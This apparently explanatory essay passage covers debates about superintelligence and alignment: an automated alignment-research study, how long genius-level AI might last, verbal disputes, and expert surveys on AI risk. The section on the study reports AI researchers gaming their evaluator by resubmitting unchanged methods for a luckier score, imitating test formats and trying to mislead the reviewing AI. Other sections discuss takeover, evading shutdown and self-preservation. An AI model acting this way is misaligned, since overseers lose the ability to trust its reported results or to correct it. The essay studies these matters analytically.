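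Rogero answered that the basic problem, that nobody can give an AI a specific goal, is the same for weak and powerful AI. On this view, anyone who could make a weak AI steer entirely by human values, even on reflection, would understand minds so well that most of the knowledge would carry over to superintelligence. Greenblatt replied that by alignment he meant only that the AI would robustly pursue the intended aims in practice while people relied on it for safety research.

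The dispute over whether weaker AI could "solve alignment" is therefore partly about what "alignment" means. If it means giving an AI human values that survive any amount of reflection, a system that already had such values would have little left to solve. If it means making an AI a dependable researcher, that AI could help make its successor dependable too. But Rogero and Greenblatt also disagree about how much partial alignment helps. Rogero believes it makes powerful AI basically no safer until the problem is very nearly solved, while Greenblatt believes it could make a large difference.

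Another commenter, Simon Lermen, questioned whether more labour would solve the problem. He compared alignment to an excavation. If the ground is all sand, enough people with shovels will clear it, and a country of AI researchers would clear it much faster. But he suspects there is bedrock under the sand, meaning fundamental problems that need breakthroughs beyond human ability. Nobody knows how deep the sand goes, and progress on the top layer won't reveal it.

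### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI can already do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would correct faults in small open models. They chose ten faults that researchers could already measure, including deception, power seeking, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

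For each fault, AI agents first surveyed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The five shared their results and could build on one another's code. They could not use training data written by a stronger model, so the small model could not improve by imitating a better one.

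The score was designed to discourage narrow fixes. On each of three to five tests, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the three gaps would score 40 per cent, the same as one that closed 40 per cent of each. A method that made no progress on any one test would score zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

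The best-scoring methods improved the models on all ten faults, including on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. When the automated researchers tried to improve the score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others, so choosing a varied set of tests was still an important job for people.

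For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The conditions were unequal, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat it as a direct contest. Still, starting the AI from a human idea didn't improve its results, which suggests it didn't need an expert to choose its direction on these problems.

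It was also cheap. Five automated researchers at about $4 an hour each would cost around $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips used for training. One human at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

In most of these experiments, a strong model corrected much weaker ones, but alignment plans need AI to help align a successor stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

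This is encouraging, but the two models were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The unfinished model had already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the score on the same kind of audit used to measure the result, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

A plan for genius-level AI would have to repeat such a step many times, with each generation helping to align a slightly better one. Small steps are easier, but the risks add up. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 60 per cent.

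Monitors found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans, and some attempts combined these tactics. Only resubmitting ever worked, and only by luck. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. But Chen and colleagues note that their AI made little effort to avoid detection. An AI more strongly driven to raise its score might tamper with the scoring.

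They limit their claims to faults that public tests or automated audits can measure, and did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The faults that matter most in a far-superhuman AI may be rare or absent in weaker models, so there would be no test to improve on. Some might appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than general ability, which is easier to measure.

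The results are strong evidence that AI below genius level can speed up the crisp part of alignment research. They provide little evidence about the fuzzy part, where Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors. The results give good reason for hope to anyone who thinks alignment is mostly a long list of measurable faults, but a reader who agrees with Lermen about the bedrock can accept them all and be as worried as before.

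### How quickly might AI pass through genius level?

MIRI expects AI to spend little time near the level of the best human scientists, and gives the board game Go as one example. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and far surpassed every human player after three days.

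MIRI also points out that human ability is an arbitrary place for progress to stop. Evolution could not easily give people larger brains, because larger heads need a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. A developer who wants ten times the computing power, however, can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. Developers can also redesign software quickly, even after deploying it, and an AI that helps with one redesign can speed up the next. MIRI therefore expects weak AI to have a strange mix of skills above and below the human level, and strong AI to be well outside the human range. There may never be a period when AI matches human scientists at everything.

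Critics within AI safety reply that how quickly AI passes through the human range depends on where one starts counting. Computers played Go at a reasonable amateur level for about eight years before they became unbeatable, and chess programs took about 40 years to go from ordinary human ability to far beyond it. AI has also been writing essays and code within the human range for several years. These examples are a fair answer to the claim that AI surpasses people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. They are less useful for judging how long genius-level AI would last, because they mostly measure how long AI took to approach the level of the best humans rather than how long it stayed near that level.

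Go is also a poor guide because a program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, and the rules always determine who won. Scientific research has no equally clear test of success, and failed experiments take time and money. Progress beyond genius level could therefore be much slower than it was in Go, at least outside mathematics and programming.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which would affect the length of the genius-level stage differently:

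- **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. Progress on this route has been fairly steady, so people might have some warning.
- **New methods.** Somebody invents a better way to build or train AI. Nobody can predict when, so the stage could end suddenly.
- **Groups.** Many AI systems cooperate so well that together they can do what none could do alone, perhaps as a fully automated company.
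- **Recursive self-improvement.** This might lead to explosive growth or lose momentum quickly.

AI could advance along all four routes at once, and progress on one could help with the others. The group route makes it harder to estimate when the genius-level stage ends. A well-organised population of genius-level copies might count as superintelligent by DeepMind's definition, which compares AI with large groups of experts. Reviewers could still follow each copy's work, but the copies would be so numerous and well coordinated that perhaps nobody would understand what the whole group was doing.

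Several bottlenecks could make the stage longer.

| Bottleneck | How it might slow AI | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, practice and data made by AI |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Profits from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Today's kind of neural network proves insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
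| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | More and better artificial researchers |
| Human concepts | AI trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning by direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | AI that helps create and run new tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or the public restrict AI after accidents or misuse | Competition between companies or countries |

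Genewein and colleagues don't know which of these would stop progress and which would only delay it. A plan that uses AI to do alignment research also depends on what the bottleneck limits. A shortage of data might prevent companies from training better models but still let them run as many copies of the existing ones as they liked, which would be nearly ideal for such a plan. A shortage of chips would reduce the number of automated alignment researchers too.

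The evaluation bottleneck is more troublesome. If nobody could tell whether an AI above the human level was getting better, self-improvement might stall, and the stage would last longer. But people also couldn't tell whether the AI was aligned. And AI could keep improving at tasks with clear answers, such as programming, while a lack of good tests held up alignment research.

### Ten doublings

The length of the genius-level stage depends strongly on self-improvement. Suppose that AI has to double its research ability ten times to get from genius level to far-superhuman level, and that the first doubling takes six months. Both numbers are invented, because nobody knows how to measure this ability. If every doubling takes six months, growth is exponential and the stage lasts five years. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential and the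 stage is shorter. In theory, ability would then become infinite on a definite date, but real growth would run into physical limits first.

| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for all ten | Time for the last five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent longer | 13 years | 9.3 years |
| The same | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 per cent shorter | 2.2 years | 6.6 months |
| Half as long | 1 year | 11 days |

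All four cases begin with the same six months, so people who had seen only the first doubling would not know whether they had another six months or more than a decade. Amodei's statement in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun is a reason to take the shorter times seriously, but it doesn't show that each further improvement will arrive sooner than the last. Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early measurements to predict where the growth levels off.

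The last column may matter more than the total, because AI near the end of the stage would be the best available guide to the behaviour of far-superhuman AI. In the fastest-growth case, people would have a year with AI above genius level but only 11 days to study the more capable half of that range.

### What a longer stage would allow

If genius-level AI lasted for several years, people would have options they don't have today. Officials and the public could see for themselves how capable AI had become. Researchers could study when such systems become misaligned and test remedies. They could also use trusted systems to strengthen cyber defences and do jobs that would be too risky to give to superintelligent AI. One critic of MIRI guessed that a three-year stage would make a takeover about a third as likely.

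MIRI's supporters answer that extra time doesn't remove the last step, from AI that couldn't take over if it tried to AI that could. Suppose 24 relevant things change at that step. If people had seen early signs of 12 and foresaw another six, the other six would still surprise them. The critics accept that the step exists, but argue that a method tested on many earlier systems may well work on a slightly stronger one. The size of the step probably affects how many surprises remain and whether any would be fatal. A long genius-level stage would make each step smaller, because companies could release many generations of AI before one could defeat everyone.

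A long stage could also be dangerous. Genius-level AI might be misaligned, and Greenblatt's scenario for a takeover without further advances in capability requires only several years of careless deployment. More time helps if people use it to check the AI and improve their defences, but it could increase the risk if they use it to put unchecked AI in charge of more of the economy.

### When the stage is too short

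Suppose genius-level AI took three months to find a method for aligning far-superhuman AI, and people then needed nine months to check it. If the stage lasted five years, they would have four years left to correct mistakes and apply the method. If it lasted one year, they would finish checking just as far-superhuman AI arrived. In the fastest case in the table, the first two doublings would take nine of those 12 months, so most of the tests would be on systems far weaker than the one people needed to align.

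Developers who ran out of time could use the method without finishing the checks, or they could ask a newer, more capable AI to do the checking. But that AI's own alignment would be in question, and people could not check its verdict if its reasoning was beyond human understanding. Either way, developers would be relying on unverified work to control a far-superhuman AI, and the method would have to succeed the first time. In practice, they would be using a plan for genius-level AI on far-superhuman AI, although the plan's designers might never have asked whether it was good enough for that.

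Developers could also stop training more capable systems until the checking was finished, so the length of the stage would be partly up to them. Greenblatt hopes to combine automated research with a delay of perhaps a few years. But one company that stopped would gain little if its competitors carried on, and Rogero expects the leading companies to go straight past any safe level in pursuit of greater capability. A developer that plans to use genius-level AI for alignment therefore also needs a way to keep everyone else near that level. It needs this from the start, because no one could tell from the first doubling how much time was left.

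## Do the disagreements remain once the capability level is fixed?

People who argue about whether, and at what point, AI development should stop may mean different machines by "superintelligence". If so, some of their disagreement will disappear once they describe the machines they mean. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for how much disagreement remains.

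### Banning the word

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them and they always face each other. People disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. He has been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. People who accept both facts can disagree only about what "go round" means. If they disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, defining "go round" would not help, and they would have to look at the animal.

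To apply the test, the parties restate their claims without the disputed word. They then look for a new sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. As a rough check that it was part of that dispute, reasonable people who came to agree on whether the new sentence is true should then agree on the old one. If the parties find no such sentence, the dispute was probably wholly verbal. Otherwise they have a substantive disagreement, and they can repeat the test on any doubtful word in the new sentence. For example, someone who replaces "superintelligence" with "much more intelligent than humans" may next have to drop "intelligent" and say what the machine can do.

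The test can fail when a word expresses an idea so basic that no other words can state the dispute. Chalmers thinks this might happen with "good" in a language with no other moral terms. It is unlikely to happen with "superintelligence", because people can instead describe how fast a system runs, how many copies of it there are and what tasks it can perform.

When a term has two competing definitions, Chalmers suggests giving each its own label. In arguments about superintelligence, "genius-level AI" and "far-superhuman AI" serve as those labels.

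A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers points out that a court may have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and that its decision can change people's lives. The Sanders and Casar bill could raise the same kind of question, even if the judge and the developer agreed about everything the machine could do.

People can also seem to agree because they use the same word for different things. Two campaigners may both want to prohibit superintelligence, although one would allow a country of geniuses in a datacenter and the other would not. They will discover the disagreement when someone has to define superintelligence in the law.

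*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophy paper, warns that using the test to dismiss a philosophical debate as a quarrel about words carries "a heavy burden of proof", because it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. Many writers on AI also choose their words carefully, so anyone who calls their disputes verbal should be able to show that no disagreement remains once the word is removed.

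### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

In April 2026, one of Amodei's critics started an online debate by claiming that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence, and that many people misjudge Anthropic because they assume he does. The critic defined believing in superintelligence as thinking that intelligence beyond the human level brings much greater power to steer the world, and that people can in practice build a system that intelligent.

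The critic relied on Amodei's two long essays and on much older remarks, including some from a 2017 panel. On that panel, Amodei said that AI might not have to learn all of human morality, because people might need only systems that carried out particular engineering tasks. The critic also reported that several Anthropic employees thought Amodei took superintelligence less seriously than they did. That report is hearsay, and a remark from 2017 is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks about AI in 2026.

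Some readers answered that a country of geniuses in a datacenter plainly is a superintelligence, and that Amodei only expects it to solve problems more slowly than other people expect. One of them looked up other people's definitions of the word, including Bostrom's, and found that they were similar and that none specified how much the machine would change the world. This reader concluded that the critic had included a prediction about impact in the definition, and should have said that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than the critic does.

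The critic replied that the word was a loose label for a bundle of concepts and beliefs, and offered to use a better one if somebody suggested it. The critic argued that Amodei's behaviour makes more sense if he is much less convinced of the whole bundle than the critic is. One of the beliefs is that a vastly smarter mind could take less than a couple of decades to develop advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. The critic allowed that Amodei might reject only this belief, but suspected that he was also imagining a much weaker machine when he thought about minds smarter than humans.

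Chalmers's test gives different results for the two disputes mixed together here. The critic and the readers were arguing about how to describe Amodei, and their dispute was mostly verbal. Without the word "superintelligence", they could agree that he expects a country of geniuses, and that he expects less from still more intelligent AI than the critic does. But even without the word, the critic and Amodei could still disagree about how soon a mind far beyond any genius would develop nanotechnology, a question that a definition can't settle.

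### What remains after the word has gone

Another reader suggested three things Amodei and the critic might still disagree about: how intelligent a machine can get, how much real-world obstacles would limit even a very intelligent machine, and whether people and AI would choose to hold back from changes the AI could make. The reader guessed that they disagree mostly about the obstacles, partly about holding back, and less about how intelligent a machine can get.

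Amodei's essays support this guess, since he expects AI to go beyond genius level but thinks outside factors would limit what it could achieve.

It matters which part of the disagreement is largest. Suppose the critic expects far-superhuman AI to develop a new manufacturing technology in two years, and Amodei expects it to take 20. He might think the work itself would take 20 years, even at the AI's top speed. Or he might agree that the AI could finish in two, but expect people to spend another 18 on safety tests, new laws and public debate. His forecast for a well-behaved AI is the same in both cases. But a misaligned AI would have no reason to wait for the laws and the debate. It would still need 20 years if the work itself takes that long, but only two if most of the delay comes from people's caution.

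One reader suggested that Amodei might believe in superintelligence but prefer not to use it for rapid change. The critic thought that nobody could coherently hold both views, and that in Amodei's case this was indistinguishable from not believing in superintelligence. That seems wrong, because a believer and a nonbeliever would make different forecasts about a misaligned AI. A believer who wants people to use superintelligence slowly has a strong reason to worry about an AI that ignores that wish.

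Amodei may also not say everything he believes. Some readers suspected he avoids discussing far-superhuman AI for political reasons. If so, his silence shows little about what he expects. Another reader thought he regards such AI as somebody else's responsibility, because his company isn't planning to build it yet.

### Three ways to assume a different level

When one person accuses another of assuming the wrong level of AI, the accusation can mean three things.

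- **A different use of the word.** One person calls a country of geniuses a superintelligence and the other doesn't. They can end this disagreement by describing the system they mean.
- **A different forecast.** One person expects the most capable AI in 2035 to be at about genius level, and the other expects it to be far beyond. They may use every word in the same way. At least one of them will turn out to be wrong.
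- **A different choice of stage.** One person makes plans for genius-level AI and leaves what comes next to governments, later researchers or the AI itself. The other thinks that somebody has to plan for the next stage now.

Only the difference in how people use the word "superintelligence" is verbal. Choosing which stage to plan for can be unwise, though it isn't true or false as a forecast is. A company that leaves far-superhuman AI to its successors assumes that they will have enough time to prepare, which they won't if the genius-level stage lasts only a few months. The choice therefore often depends on a forecast, even when the person choosing has never stated one.

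A few questions can separate these possibilities. What could the system you have in mind do, and how many copies of it would there be? How likely is it that someone will have built a much more capable system by 2035? Who should prepare for that more capable system, and when should they start? Amodei has answered the question about abilities in much more detail than the one about likelihood.

### Four claims restated

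The table applies these distinctions to four common claims. Its last column gives the question two people could still dispute after agreeing on which system they were discussing.

| Claim | Different use of words | Different forecast | Different choice of stage | What remains at a fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence cannot be controlled | It may mean a million expert-level copies or one mind far beyond any person | When, if ever, somebody will build either | A plan may contain controls for genius-level AI only | Could people correct or stop this system if its goals were wrong? |
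| AI could take over | "AI" may mean today's agents or a far-superhuman mind | How capable AI will be by 2040 | An estimate may leave out the risk from later systems | Could this system defeat people who had AI of their own, and would it try? |
| AI can solve alignment | "Alignment" may mean dependable work or values that survive any amount of reflection | How long people will be able to check the AI's research | A developer may align one model and leave the rest to it | Could this system do the research reliably before it was able to take over? |
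| Development should stop | "Stop" may mean today, at genius level or just short of far-superhuman AI | How soon AI will reach a dangerous level | A company may make rules for its next model and leave later limits to governments | Could people enforce a stop at this level, and would it be worth what they gave up? |

The claim about control concerns what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. Replying "that is decades away" doesn't address this claim, because a forecast that nobody will build one this century makes the problem less urgent but doesn't make the machine any easier to control.

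The claim that AI could take over is less clear, because "could" may refer to what an AI is able to do or to how likely a takeover is. Someone may accept that a far-superhuman AI would be able to take over but deny that a takeover could happen this century, because they expect no such AI to exist before the century ends.

Fixing the level of AI may not be enough to settle the disagreement about alignment. Greenblatt and Rogero discussed the same imaginary system and still used "alignment" in different ways, so they would have to avoid that word as well.

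The claim that development should stop is partly about values, so no description of the system would fully settle it. Two people could agree on the chance of disaster at every level of AI capability and still disagree about whether to accept it, for instance because one of them has an illness that AI might cure.

### What podcast guests disagree about

A single online debate is too little evidence to tell how common verbal disputes are. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of conversations, the interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each argument into premises and label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes or a value judgement. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where their premises conflicted.

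Of 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk by different speakers, 82 per cent had incompatible conclusions. The figure was 37 per cent for AI's effects on employment and 26 per cent for its effects on human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different beliefs about causes and different forecasts. Definitions mattered more in the debate about relationships, where people disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection.

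Koçak and colleagues, for example, compare the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually and finding countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy thinks guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. According to Koçak and colleagues, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The first disagreement is about AI's future capability level, but the second could remain even among people who had the same machine in mind.

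These results are evidence that the debate about existential risk is not mostly a confusion over words. However, the method may miss some of the confusion. Speakers often don't define their terms, and the language models had to infer about 40 per cent of the definitions they recorded. If two guests used "superintelligence" for different machines without saying so, the models might have classified their disagreement as one about causes. The sample is also smaller than the number of pairs suggests, since all 9,182 come from matching 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones.

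### A survey that defined AGI

The podcast guests had not agreed on definitions beforehand. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave all his respondents the same definition of AGI: AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists and may have other advanced abilities. In scientific ability, this is close to Amodei's powerful AI.

Field surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

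| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
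| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own that people could switch off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself. Yet 77 per cent of all respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

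Even forecasts about AGI itself differed, although everyone had read the same definition of it. Academics were much more inclined than safety researchers to think AGI was too distant to worry about and to doubt that existing methods could produce it.

Field's definition of AGI may have made little difference to the responses about control, because those statements refer to "our AIs", "future AIs" and "sufficiently advanced AIs" rather than AGI. One respondent might have pictured switching off a chatbot, and another an AI that had already copied itself to servers around the world. Some of the gap between the tool view and the agent view could therefore be verbal. Field concludes that some disagreements come from different ideas of what AI is. The high level of agreement about catastrophic risks could also be partly verbal, since one respondent might have had an AI takeover in mind and another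 a terrorist attack carried out with AI's help.

Field also suggests that some sceptics may simply not know the arguments. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, thought that we can always switch AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about such ideas, so familiarity may be a result of concern as well as a cause. Some of the links were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

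Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported his study. There were also very few of them, possibly just seven, which would fit all their average ratings. Their near-unanimous rejection of the off switch therefore can't be taken as the view of the whole field.

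### Eight weeks of argument

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, careful study should make sceptics less sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were domain experts and generalist forecasters (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 2024).

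The full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

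Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population or economy below a very low level for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, still about 170 times the sceptics' figure. The highest final estimate from a sceptic was 2 per cent, below the lowest from a concerned participant, which was 2.4 per cent.

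Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this gap. The sceptics' median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points after weeks of studying the arguments, which also counts against Field's suggestion.

The groups also agreed that "powerful AI" would probably be developed by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, which is less demanding than Amodei's definition. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

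That difference of 405 years comes partly from different expectations about what follows powerful AI. The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that AI would take longer to acquire physical abilities than cognitive ones. They also thought it more likely that people would develop powerful AI without using it widely. The concerned group thought that powerful AI could quickly become a dangerous superintelligence. Both groups had accepted the same definition of powerful AI, but they disagreed sharply about the remaining 5 per cent of domains and about the next level of AI.

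Concerned participants and sceptics also disagreed about matters that have little to do with the capability level. The concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced AI would be very likely to develop dangerous goals. The sceptics accepted that it might, but saw no strong reason to expect dangerous goals rather than harmless ones. The two groups had different views on whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI, and on how well society would respond to the danger.

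### Supposing that AI has a given ability

In another part of the project, participants gave their estimates again, assuming AI had shown a particular ability by 2030. This comes closer to fixing the capability level. For each ability, the table compares one sceptic with one concerned participant. They were selected, as pairs or individually, for being near the middle on Rosenberg and colleagues' measures of how much the new information would affect their estimates.

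| Ability shown by 2030 | Sceptic's estimate before | Sceptic's estimate if shown | Concerned estimate before | Concerned estimate if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.20% | 0.22% | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 0.10% | 0.12% | 9% | 10% |
| A robot follows ordinary instructions to build a complicated model car | 1.10% | 1.10% | 17.5% | 21% |

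The gap in percentage points would grow in all three cases. Some other sceptics would change their minds more. The sceptics' median estimate would be 1 per cent if AI showed that it could copy itself and evade shutdown, and 0.1 per cent if it didn't. But the median sceptic gave AI only a 1 per cent chance of showing this by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If AI made the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year, ten participants would consider a catastrophe more likely, eight would consider it less likely, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very capable AI, and others thought it would show how dangerous AI might soon become. They agreed on what the event was, so their disagreement was not about the meaning of words.

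These answers don't fully isolate the effect of the capability level. The question set a minimum ability for 2030, but the two groups may have expected very different machines over the following 70 years. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The similar totals don't show that the groups agreed about takeover, because some of these outcomes could result from people misusing AI.

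The participants are not a fair sample of opinion, since the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended some of the concerned group. Participants gave their answers only weeks after the release of GPT-4, so their estimates reflect their views in 2023. Some concerned participants lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything a sceptic had said.

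Later evidence suggests that people in both camps underestimated how fast AI would improve. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, summarises a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, from which it had recruited all 11 sceptics. Superforecasters in that tournament had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. This is a good reason to expect capable AI sooner than they did, but much weaker evidence about whether such AI would have dangerous goals. A sceptic could accept the faster timetable without changing their argument about goals.

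A stricter test would have forecasters consider the same AI, with its capability level fully specified. They could suppose that in 2030 a company runs a million copies of an AI slightly better than the best human experts, at 50 times human speed, and that nobody builds anything more capable for five years. They would estimate the chance of a takeover in those five years, then do the same for a far-superhuman AI. If their estimates still differed by a factor of 100, different definitions of "superintelligence" or different forecasts of AI's future level could not explain the gap.
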